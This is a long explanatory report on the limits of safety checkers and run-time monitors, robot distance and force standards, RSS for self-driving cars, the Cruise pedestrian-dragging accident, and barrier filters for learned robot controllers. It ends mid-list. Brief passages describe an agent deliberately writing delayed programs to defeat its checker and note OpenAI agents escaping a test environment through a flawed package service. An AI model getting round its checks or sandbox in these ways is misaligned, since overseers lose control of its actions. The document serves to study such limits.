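A program could search for a certificate of its own safety, issued under a fixed rulebook, and delete a database if it finds one. If the rulebook allowed such a certificate, the program would find it and delete the database, so the certificate would be false. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies the program. The program then never finds a certificate and never deletes the database, so it is safe even though the rulebook can't certify it.

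If the verifier is *n* bits long, the program needs about *n* bits plus a constant for the surrounding code. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters. The surrounding code took up 938 to 949 characters, so it makes up most of the program when the verifier is short and very little of it when the verifier is long. None of the four verifiers approved the program built for it, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

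Engineers who know that their rulebook is sound can see that the omitted program is safe and add it by hand, but the extended rulebook then omits another program, and so on without end. This is a real limit on rulebooks, but an airline loses little from the omission because the program would never have rebooked a passenger. The theorem does not show how many useful programs a good rulebook has to omit.

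### What a time limit changes

Most real systems stop a program that runs too long. If the limit is *T* steps, a checker can always find out whether the program deletes the database within that limit by running it in isolation for *T* steps. For some programs, no checker that is always right can be much faster.

The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the verdict is "permitted", the program deletes the database, and if the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is therefore wrong. A checker that is always right must take so long that the program runs out of time, which means *T* steps, up to a constant factor. The program is short even though it must contain the number *T*, because a limit of a billion steps takes only 30 bits to write down.

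Pérez-Acle ran eight checkers against programs built this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the full run was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden command.

The same argument applies even though real computers have finite memory. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it is still running after that many steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A checker can in principle wait for that to happen. But with only 300 bits of memory, which is less than 40 bytes, the wait could be as long as 2³⁰⁰ steps. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

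A fast check before the run must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no verdict. The slow check is reliable only under two further conditions. The system must stop the program after *T* steps, because a deletion at step *T* + 1 would pass the check. The trial must also use the same data as the real run. Pérez-Acle's programs have fixed inputs, but a rebooking program reads a database that may change between the trial and the real run.

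### Random programs

To see how often these difficulties arise without anyone trying to cause them, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a very simple computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not performed that action by then.

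Short tests missed many of the longest unsafe programs, those with 24 instructions. An 8-step test wrongly permitted 30.2% of them, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across programs of all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

The confidentiality test, by contrast, wrongly rejected a small share of compliant programs however long it ran, between 0.03% and 0.37% depending on program length. At the two test lengths that Pérez-Acle examined in detail, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds. If one run publishes a 0 every three steps and the other every five, the two reports will have different lengths at almost any cut-off, even though neither would ever reveal the secret to a reader who ignores timing.

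The results suggest that few programs delay a forbidden action for a long time unless somebody writes them to. However, Pérez-Acle left out programs whose true category he could not establish, and these may include some that break the rule very late. Random instructions are also a poor model of working software. A program that processes bookings one by one might run for hours before reaching an unusual record that triggers a deletion, even if nobody intended harm.

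The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps. As a control, Pérez-Acle wrote a similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million, and it failed at step 1,001.

### Approving some safe programs instead of all

The airline doesn't need a checker that recognises every safe program. It needs one that approves the programs its staff depend on and never approves an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle's positive result describes when this is possible. Let *P* be the set of all programs that obey the rule and *O* the smaller set that the checker is obliged to approve. The checker approves some set *A*, and it does its job if

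*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

A checker that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if a program can decide membership in some such *A*. If the checker may never reach a verdict on some programs, it is enough that certificates can cover *A*.

Suppose the staff need only programs that go through a list of passengers once and call the rebooking tool for each. The airline can define a small language in which loops always end and no command deletes anything. A parser can quickly check from a program's text whether it is written in this language. Every program in the language is safe, provided that the rebooking tool itself never deletes the database. The checker rejects the Goldbach program without using any facts about primes.

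The result doesn't help if the airline insists on approving *every* safe program, since *O* then equals *P* and the impossibility returns. Between these extremes, the loss of safe programs depends on how well the approved class fits the work. Pérez-Acle measured this loss for a crude class, using programs small enough to classify completely. Approving only programs that contained no forbidden action anywhere in their code let through 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Better analysis recovers much of that loss. Methods that give a verdict only when they have proof were able to decide the safety rule for 98.2% of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, and none of those verdicts was wrong.

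Widely used systems already make this trade-off. Linux lets users extend the core of the operating system with small programs called eBPF, and its verifier admits only those it can prove safe. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum gives each transaction a computation budget, so a guarantee that a program never does something only has to hold within that budget. With proof-carrying code, the programmer supplies a proof along with the program, and the receiving computer only has to check the proof. Schneider notes that a compiler can write the proof automatically for some policies.

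Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted classes of programs and dismissed them for superintelligence. They argue that such a machine would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input, and that problems like epidemics and poverty are too large for programs simple enough to verify. They may be right that some valuable work needs programs no verifier can handle. But the restriction can apply to what the machine submits instead of to the machine itself. In their proof about the action boundary, Moon and Varshney assumed nothing about the model beyond the type of its actions, so they did not have to analyse the model. How much of the work on an epidemic would fit into verifiable programs is an empirical question.

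### Monitoring the program while it runs

The airline could also let any program run and use a run-time monitor to block the deletion if the program attempts it. This avoids the halting problem because the monitor does not have to predict whether the Goldbach program will ever find an exception and reach the deletion command.

Schneider's result that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties follows from what such a monitor can observe. It observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a rule that depends on what would have happened in another. This excludes exact confidentiality, because whether publishing a 0 reveals the secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different. The monitor also cannot rely on later steps to correct a violation, so it must act as soon as the run would be unacceptable if the program stopped there. Finally, it must reject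 a bad run after a finite number of steps, which excludes rules that only require something to happen eventually. A rule that meets all three constraints is a safety property.

Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file can serve as an enforceable substitute for confidentiality. It keeps the file's contents out of messages, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. Monitors can also be combined, so an airline can build a long policy from short ones. For example, running one monitor that blocks deletions and another that blocks messages after a secret file has been read enforces both rules.

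Schneider illustrates a drawback of halting with a rule that an online seller, once paid, may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything else, but it cannot make the program provide the service. If the program crashes after taking the payment, the customer gets nothing, even though the program hasn't broken the rule.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress and insert actions. Suppose the airline's rule is that no run may end with a payment but no ticket. This is not a safety property, because a run that breaks the rule by stopping after the payment would obey it if a ticket followed. A halting monitor would have to block every payment that comes before its ticket. An editing monitor can hold the payment back while the program continues, then release the payment and the ticket together once the program issues the ticket,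 so no payment goes through if the program crashes first.

This works only for actions that can be delayed. If the program needs the bank's authorisation code before it can issue the ticket, the monitor cannot supply the code without making the payment. An editing monitor is also harder to trust than one that only halts the program, because it takes actions of its own, so a bug could make it charge a customer twice.

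Engineers can combine monitoring with analysis before the program runs. Schneider describes prototypes, for Intel processors and for Java, that insert a monitor's checks into the program's code and then remove those that analysis proves unnecessary. Because of the halting problem, the analysis can't always reach a conclusion. When it doesn't, the check stays in, so the program runs somewhat slower but is no less safe, as long as the tool that rewrites it is correct.

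### How far the theorems reach

Pérez-Acle suggests three questions for deciding whether his main theorems apply to an agent. Does it submit programs in a fully general language with no limit on running time? Does the rule concern what programs visibly do, not just their text? Must every verdict have evidence that a machine can check? For the airline assistant with its sixteen tools, the answer to the first question is no, and ordinary code can check each call. For a coding agent with an unrestricted command line, all three answers may be yes.

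Even then, the theorems prove only that every checker of a certain kind fails on some program. They don't show whether an agent will ever write that program, so they don't give a probability of harm. An agent with no reason to defeat its checker may never do so, but one trying to get past it could deliberately write a program with a long delay. The low error rates on random programs would then mean very little.

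The theorems also assume that someone has identified the forbidden action correctly and that every command does what its definition states. Real systems often violate the second assumption. Even a checker that could solve the halting problem would have approved the requests that let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment if its description of the package service left out the flaw they exploited.

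## Speed and distance rules for robots and cars near people

A monitor can block a database deletion at the moment a program attempts it, but a distance rule has to act before a robot arm gets too close to a person, because the arm keeps moving while the sensors react and the brakes take hold. Engineers calculate how early the rule must act from the speeds of the people and machines involved.

For factory robots, the main rules are in ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2016 ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share a workspace with people. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists the four types of operation it allows. In two of them, a robot near a person either stands still under monitoring or moves only as someone guides it by hand. The other two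 let it keep working. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot stays far enough away from people to stop in time. Under *power and force limiting*, it may touch people, but not hard enough to hurt them.

### Stopping in time

The first method depends on the *protective separation distance*, the shortest distance the rules allow between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* explains that this distance must leave the robot enough room to stop before the two collide, and that the controller updates it whenever either of them moves. With steady braking, a simple version of the formula is:

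*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + ½*v*ᵣ*T*ₛ + *C*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed towards the person, *T*ᵣ the time the robot takes to react and *T*ₛ the time it then takes to stop. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm approaches at 1.0 m/s. The arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

- The person keeps walking for the full 0.4 seconds and covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
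- The arm continues at full speed while it reacts and covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m.
- While braking, the arm moves at half its original speed on average and covers ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m.
- The allowance *C* adds 0.20 m for measurement error and for reach, since a sensor may locate someone's chest while their hand is stretched out in front.

The total is 1.09 m. The arm would have to start braking at 1.59 m to stop with half a metre to spare, as in the earlier factory example.

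Every term depends on an assumption that may fail. If worn brakes take 0.45 seconds to stop the arm, the distance grows to about 1.4 m. A person who runs makes a bigger difference:

| | Walking at 1.6 m/s, arm at 1.0 m/s | Running at 3 m/s, arm at 1.0 m/s | Running at 3 m/s, arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.64 m | 1.20 m | 0.75 m |
| Arm's movement while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
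| Arm's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 1.65 m | 1.04 m |

An arm set to brake at 1.09 m therefore brakes too late for a runner. Even if the sensors are exact and the runner's hands are at their sides, the two meet after about 0.29 seconds, with the arm still moving at nearly 0.4 m/s. One remedy, shown in the last column, is to halve the arm's speed. With the same brakes, it then stops in half the time, so 1.09 m is enough even for someone running at 3 m/s. However, the arm works more slowly all day to allow for a rare event.

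This trade-off gives engineers a reason to track people precisely. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* notes that factories typically set one constant speed based on the worst possible collision at a workplace, which slows production. Its system instead uses trained models to locate people and lets the robot speed up when everyone is far away. The allowance *C* can cover an error of a few centimetres in someone's position, but it doesn't help if the detector misses the person altogether, because the controller may then speed the arm up.

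### Limits on contact

The second method accepts that the robot will sometimes touch people. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact, and Certifico reproduces the definitions. In *transient* contact, the robot bumps a body part that can recoil. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot can clamp the body part against something, such as a table.

ISO/TS 15066 supplies data for setting limits that avoid pain or discomfort, according to Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction*. A3's *Robotiq Explains ISO/TS 15066* says the data include pain onset, the level at which growing pressure first becomes painful. Researchers measure it by pressing a blunt probe against a volunteer with increasing force until the volunteer reports pain. Repeating this on many people and body parts produces limits well below the level at which blunt contact causes serious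 injury, although some people will feel pain sooner than others.

Engineers also have to find out how hard a particular robot hits. In *Collaborative Robotics*, Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012) tested a device for measuring robot collision forces and used it to assess the measures then under discussion for the specification.

A simple model turns a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a spring that absorbs all the energy of the collision, so ½*μv*² = *F*²/2*k*, and therefore:

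*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

In this formula, *F* is the largest permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the body part and *μ* combines the two moving masses, with 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body part). Suppose the moving part of the arm weighs 12 kg and the body part weighs 4 kg. Then *μ* is 3 kg. If the stiffness is 30,000 N/m and the limit is 150 newtons, the arm may move at up to 0.5 m/s. At the 1.0 m/s of the earlier example, it would hit with 300 newtons, twice the limit.

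If the arm clamps the body part against a table, the body part cannot recoil, so all 12 kg counts and the permitted speed falls to 0.25 m/s. The controller must also stop the motors from pushing, or the force could keep growing after the first impact.

These limits do not protect people from a robot holding a knife. A force of 150 newtons spread over a 5 cm² pad produces a pressure of 30 N/cm². The same force on 0.01 cm² of blade produces 15,000 N/cm². A sharp blade can cut skin with far less force than a blunt pad needs to cause pain, and tests with blunt probes do not measure how easily skin cuts. A controller that checks only force would therefore treat a cut to someone's hand as permitted contact.

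Engineers then have to cover the blade or go back to keeping people at a distance. The specification counts the workpiece as part of the robot system and measures the separation distance from any hazardous part, so a robot holding a knife must keep the tip as well as the arm at that distance. To do this, the controller must know which tool the robot is holding and which way it points.

### What the standards cover

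A robot arm's safety depends on its job, because a tool can make a harmless arm dangerous. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 makes this explicit by naming the parts the robot handles, its intended use and its safeguards. The 2011 version covered the robot and its tool but only implied that these were included, according to an interview in Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

The revision also absorbs ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, says the content has moved into Part 2 of the standard, which covers the finished application and is for the companies that install robots. The Robot Report adds that Part 1, for manufacturers, also includes requirements from the specification, along with new ones on cybersecurity where it affects safety. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* lists guidance on grippers and other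 tools among the additions. ISO's (2025) sales page for Part 2 still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complementary document, so engineers may find the same rules under either name.

IBF Solutions also describes a new division of robots into two classes. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard may have less reliable control systems, while the rest, which should include most industrial robots, must meet the usual higher requirements. Both classes are for workplaces. According to ISO's page, Part 2 does not cover hazards that arise when the public has access, so a robot's compliance in a factory does not mean it meets a standard for a shop or a home.

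Existing standards also fail to cover robots that balance on legs. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply to industrial sites. The formula for separation distance also suits them poorly, because it assumes that a stopped robot stays where it is. A humanoid that loses power may fall over, so stopping it can itself be unsafe. If it is 1.7 metres tall, it can hit someone 1.7 metres away, well beyond the 1.09 metres calculated for the arm.

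ISO is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, reports that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. By June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, which ISO says the committee is reviewing. The draft covers only industrial settings. Until there is a standard, companies that use humanoids bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls, as *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* points out.

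### Two cars in one lane

A factory can stop a robot arm whenever someone approaches, but a car can't drive in traffic if it stops for every nearby vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore proposed a distance rule based on how other drivers can reasonably be expected to behave. The three researchers, who worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

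Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because testing would take too long. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. The researchers estimate that a company would have to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show that it is a thousand times safer, and start again after any change to its planning software.

RSS's simplest rule tells a car how far to stay behind another in the same lane. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *u* that of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* in that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The minimum safe distance is:

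*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m, plus 0.25 m because it may still be speeding up. It is then moving at 21 m/s.
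- It needs another 21² / 8 = 55.1 m to brake to a stop.
- The front car covers 20² / 16 = 25 m before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room.

The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

Whenever the distance drops below the minimum, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes, braking at *b* or harder after ρ seconds until the distance is safe again. The proof works by induction. At the last safe moment, the distance is just enough for this response to prevent a collision, whatever the front car does within its limit. The response continues until the distance is safe or the rear car has stopped, and a stopped car may not start again until it is safe. The same argument then covers the next dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved that no collisions occur along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with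 physical motion, and carried the proof over to Python code for simulations.

The calculated distance is safe only if the assumed values are right. If a wet patch or worn tyres limit the rear car to 3 m/s², its braking distance grows to 73.5 m and the safe distance to 58.8 m. A rear car still following at 40.4 m, based on the old assumption, would hit the stopped front car at 10.5 m/s, about 38 km/h. The danger comes from the difference in how hard the two cars can brake. If neither could brake harder than 3 m/s², about 17 m would be enough.

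The rear car can estimate its own grip, but it cannot determine the front car's braking limit, *B*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*. For example, if the front car hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly, a rear car that is 40.4 m behind and responds exactly as required will still hit it at about 14 m/s. Avoiding this crash would require a gap of 65.4 m, the distance needed behind a stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that traffic could not flow normally if every car kept that far back, so regulators should choose reasonable values for these limits. The chosen values also determine which crashes the guarantee does not cover.

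### A promise about blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee zero accidents. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent all of them from hitting it, and the only way to avoid being surrounded is to stay parked. They claim only that a car following the RSS rules will never *cause* an accident. Their definition of cause is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

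In the example of the fallen tree, the front car slowed faster than the model allows, so the rear car is not to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions would occur if every road user followed the rules and stayed within the model's assumptions. But a road with a drunk driver or a burst tyre doesn't meet that condition. In such cases, RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. RSS therefore does more than allocate blame, but it doesn't guarantee that the car can avoid the accident.

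The model treats pedestrians in a similar way. Suppose someone stands at a crossing with a red light and a car approaches on green. The car can keep its normal speed on the assumption that the person will wait. If the person steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake, because "right of way is given, not taken". If the person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under the model for hitting them. This rule is defensible for traffic and might help a court, but it does not guarantee that the car will not run someone over, which is what a pedestrian would probably understand by a safety guarantee.

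The proof also assumes that the car has the correct positions and speeds of other road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat errors in perception separately and propose at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object. If each system misses an object once in 100,000 hours, both would rarely miss it together, but only if their failures are independent. They may not be, because several sensors can miss a person in an unusual position at the same time.

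### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then hit her and dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries.

Much of the public record comes from investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, analysed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with a Californian regulator. The report leaves the safety of the cars outside its scope, and the public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted. The lawyers' clients included both Cruise and General Motors, as Smith (2024) points out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two investigations into a timeline, with times measured from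 the moment the taxi hit her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The taxi is moving at about 9 km/h. |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi has accelerated to about 22 km/h. |
| −2.9 s | In the next lane, where oncoming traffic has made her stop, a Nissan hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.6 m ahead of it. |
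| −0.25 s | The taxi's software orders braking and steering. |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h. |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over with her underneath. |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good after dragging her about 6 m. |

The taxi had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide, so it did not predict that she could end up in the taxi's lane. RSS would not necessarily have predicted this either, because it calculates a car's response to each road user separately. It also assumes a limit on how fast a pedestrian can change speed, and someone thrown by a car can exceed any limit meant for walking.

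Cruise said that its taxi "unavoidably" struck her. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's finding that the taxi could have avoided her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. Stopping within 6.6 m from about 8.2 m/s takes a deceleration of about 5 m/s². After a half-second delay, only about 2.4 m is left, and stopping would take about 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. It is hard to demand a response with no delay. Koopman's stronger criticism is that the taxi had accelerated the whole time she was crossing its lane, because a trained model predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to respond.

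The dragging was a separate failure that followed from an explicit rule. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem chose between pulling over and staying put, based on who else was involved, how severe the collision seemed and where the impact was. In this case the subsystem classified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over.

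Several errors together caused that result. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) quotes Exponent's analysis that, just before the impact, the taxi's laser sensors picked up only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi did not register that it was already in the lane beside the kerb, so it set off unnecessarily to get out of the traffic lane. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software never classified them as a person. The taxi stopped because her body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

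According to Koopman, Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The rule worked as written, but it relied on an incorrect estimate of where the pedestrian was. Even a correct proof that the taxi always pulls over after a side impact would not have helped her.

A safer rule could have relied on information the taxi already had. About 0.4 seconds before the impact, the software detected something in the taxi's path that it could not identify and assumed, for braking, that it might be a person. The pull-over rule did not include this assumption. Koopman (2024) suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that after any crash with a pedestrian, the taxi should wait for a remote operator to confirm that it may move. The taxi would then only need to detect that it may have hit someone, without working out where the person is. The operators connected within five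 seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

A stopped taxi can delay an ambulance, so a rule of "never move after a collision" would be too simple. San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months about driverless taxis blocking roads, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have led Cruise to favour pulling over quickly. But at that crossing, a short wait for a human check would have done little harm compared with the injuries from the dragging.

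Cruise responded with a software update to 950 units of its driverless system. The company says that with the update, the taxi would have stayed where it was. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation after the recall. LeCun expects guardrails to improve in roughly this way, with engineers correcting them after something goes wrong, but here the correction was slow to begin. Koopman reports that Cruise's leaders regarded the accident as extremely rare and kept the taxis running, and that the company's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Until then, its taxis had carried passengers under the same pull-over rule for more than three weeks after the accident.

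## Filters that correct the motions of a learned robot controller

Engineers can put a safety filter between a robot's controller and its motors. The filter changes each proposed motion as little as needed to keep the robot in its safe set, the states it is meant never to leave. An arm that clears a table may then slow down or slide past an obstacle and carry on. If it followed a distance rule, as some cars and factory arms do, it would brake whenever the gap became too small. That would stop the work, because cups, bottles and hands are within reach all the time.

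Filters are most useful for controllers that nobody can analyse. A vision-language-action model is trained to turn camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the banana", into robot movements. One such model, π0.5, learned its movements from demonstrations and has no separate mechanism for avoiding obstacles. When researchers added obstacles to tasks it had been trained on, it hit or moved an obstacle in about four out of five runs.

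### A speed limit that tightens near the boundary

Most of these filters use a *control barrier function*, a number *h* that software calculates from the robot's state *x*. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The filter permits only motions that satisfy

*ḣ* ≥ −α*h*

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. So *h* may fall, but never faster than α times its own value. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, and on the boundary *h* may not fall at all.

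If *h* always fell as fast as the rule permits, it would follow the curve *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Every other permitted motion keeps *h* on or above that curve, so a robot that starts inside the safe set never leaves it. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace this result to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s and connect it with Lamport's idea that safety means bad things never happen.

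Some earlier versions of the rule required *ḣ* ≥ 0 everywhere, which meant that a robot could never move closer to an obstacle. The newer rule gives the robot more freedom without making it less safe. Ames and colleagues also point out that the rule works from outside the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot across the boundary, *h* is negative, −α*h* is positive, and the rule forces *h* to rise until the robot is back in the set.

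To apply the rule, the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second. Write *u*₀ for the motion that the controller proposes and *u* for the motion that the robot carries out:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

If the proposed motion satisfies the barrier rule, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest motion that does, so the rule is a hard constraint.

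### The rule in one dimension

Suppose a robot moves in a straight line towards a person standing still, and must stay at least half a metre away. Let *h* be the distance minus 0.5 m and let α be 2 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2*h*. The last column shows what the filter does if the controller commands 0.8 m/s.

| Distance | *h* | Fastest permitted approach | Result of ordering 0.8 m/s |
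|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | The robot stands still |
| 0.45 m | −0.05 m | None | The robot retreats at 0.1 m/s |

A controller that always commands top speed would bring the robot from 1.0 m to 0.57 m in the first second and to 0.51 m in the next.

The value of α determines how late the robot may slow down. With α at 10 per second, the robot could still approach at 1.0 m/s from 0.6 m away, but would then have to decelerate at 10 m/s². With α at 2, a robot moving at the same speed needs to decelerate at only 2 m/s². If the motors cannot slow the robot at the required rate, the proof no longer applies. The example also assumes that the filter sets the robot's speed directly, although motors produce forces. Filters for robot arms often make the same simplification and rely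 on a lower-level controller to follow the speeds they command.

The filter can let the robot get too close if its measurements are wrong. Suppose the sensor reads 0.15 m too long. When the person is 0.6 m away, the filter receives a reading of 0.75 m and permits 0.5 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s. The filter solves its optimisation correctly but stops the robot at a reading of 0.5 m, which is a true distance of 0.35 m and 15 cm too close.

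Now suppose the sensor is exact but the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, starting from 1.0 m. Under the rule, *h* can fall at 1.0 m/s at most, so the robot must retreat at 0.6 m/s. If it can manage only 0.3 m/s, no motion is permitted, and engineers call the problem *infeasible*. Starting further away would only postpone this, because the gap shrinks by 1.3 metres every second while the person keeps walking. A filter that treated the person as stationary would do worse, because it would let the robot approach at 1.0 m/s and the gap would close at 2.6 m/s.

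### From a camera image to a barrier

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, were the first to put a control barrier function on a vision-language-action model. Their system, AEGIS, has to work out *h* from camera images:

1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way, such as "red milk carton".
2. A trained detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points in space.
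3. Software removes stray points and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest. Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper.
4. The filter uses the gap between the two ellipsoids as *h* and corrects each command before the robot carries it out.

The last step takes about a third of a millisecond, less than 2% of the control cycle. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the system identifies the danger accurately and that both ellipsoids completely enclose what they represent. The second condition may not hold, because their software removes noise by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the cloud, and these may include the handle of a jug.

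To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated household tasks with an obstacle either next to the target object or in the robot's path. Across 1,600 runs, the share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1% for π0.5 alone to 68.9% with AEGIS. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the robot less often knocked over obstacles that then hid the objects it was looking for. But success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% in the suite of long tasks.

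Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to two causes. The perception software chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or made its ellipsoid too small, and the filter covered only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit things.

### Covering the whole arm

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *VLPSA*. Their filter divides the workspace into small cubes, marks each as free or occupied, and calculates *h* by solving Poisson's equation over the free space, so it does not depend on naming the most dangerous object. *h* is zero on all obstacles and rises smoothly with distance from them, like the temperature in an evenly heated room where every surface stays at zero degrees. The filter applies the barrier rule at hundreds of points on the arm and on any object it is holding, and thickens the obstacles to cover the gaps between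 those points.

Wilkinson and colleagues compared AEGIS, VLPSA and the unfiltered π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, with 1,600 runs each. They gave AEGIS the correct name of every obstacle, so its score does not reflect the effect of naming errors.

| | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

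VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but did not complete more tasks safely. In 39% of VLPSA's runs, the robot avoided collisions but failed the task, compared with 19% for AEGIS and 5% for the unfiltered model. Much of the added safety therefore came from runs in which the robot failed the task.

Although task success rose overall, VLPSA reduced it from 49.5% to 39.0% in the suite where the target object varies. Some failures occurred because the model, pushed off its path, tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. The share of tasks completed without a collision still rose in this suite, from 20.8% to 38.2%, because many of the unfiltered model's successes had involved collisions.

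A filter that covers the whole arm and knows the whole scene should in principle prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why theirs did not:

- The cameras never saw some obstacles, even in a simulation without sensor noise.
- Objects sometimes slipped in the gripper, so the points that the filter was protecting no longer matched the object's position.
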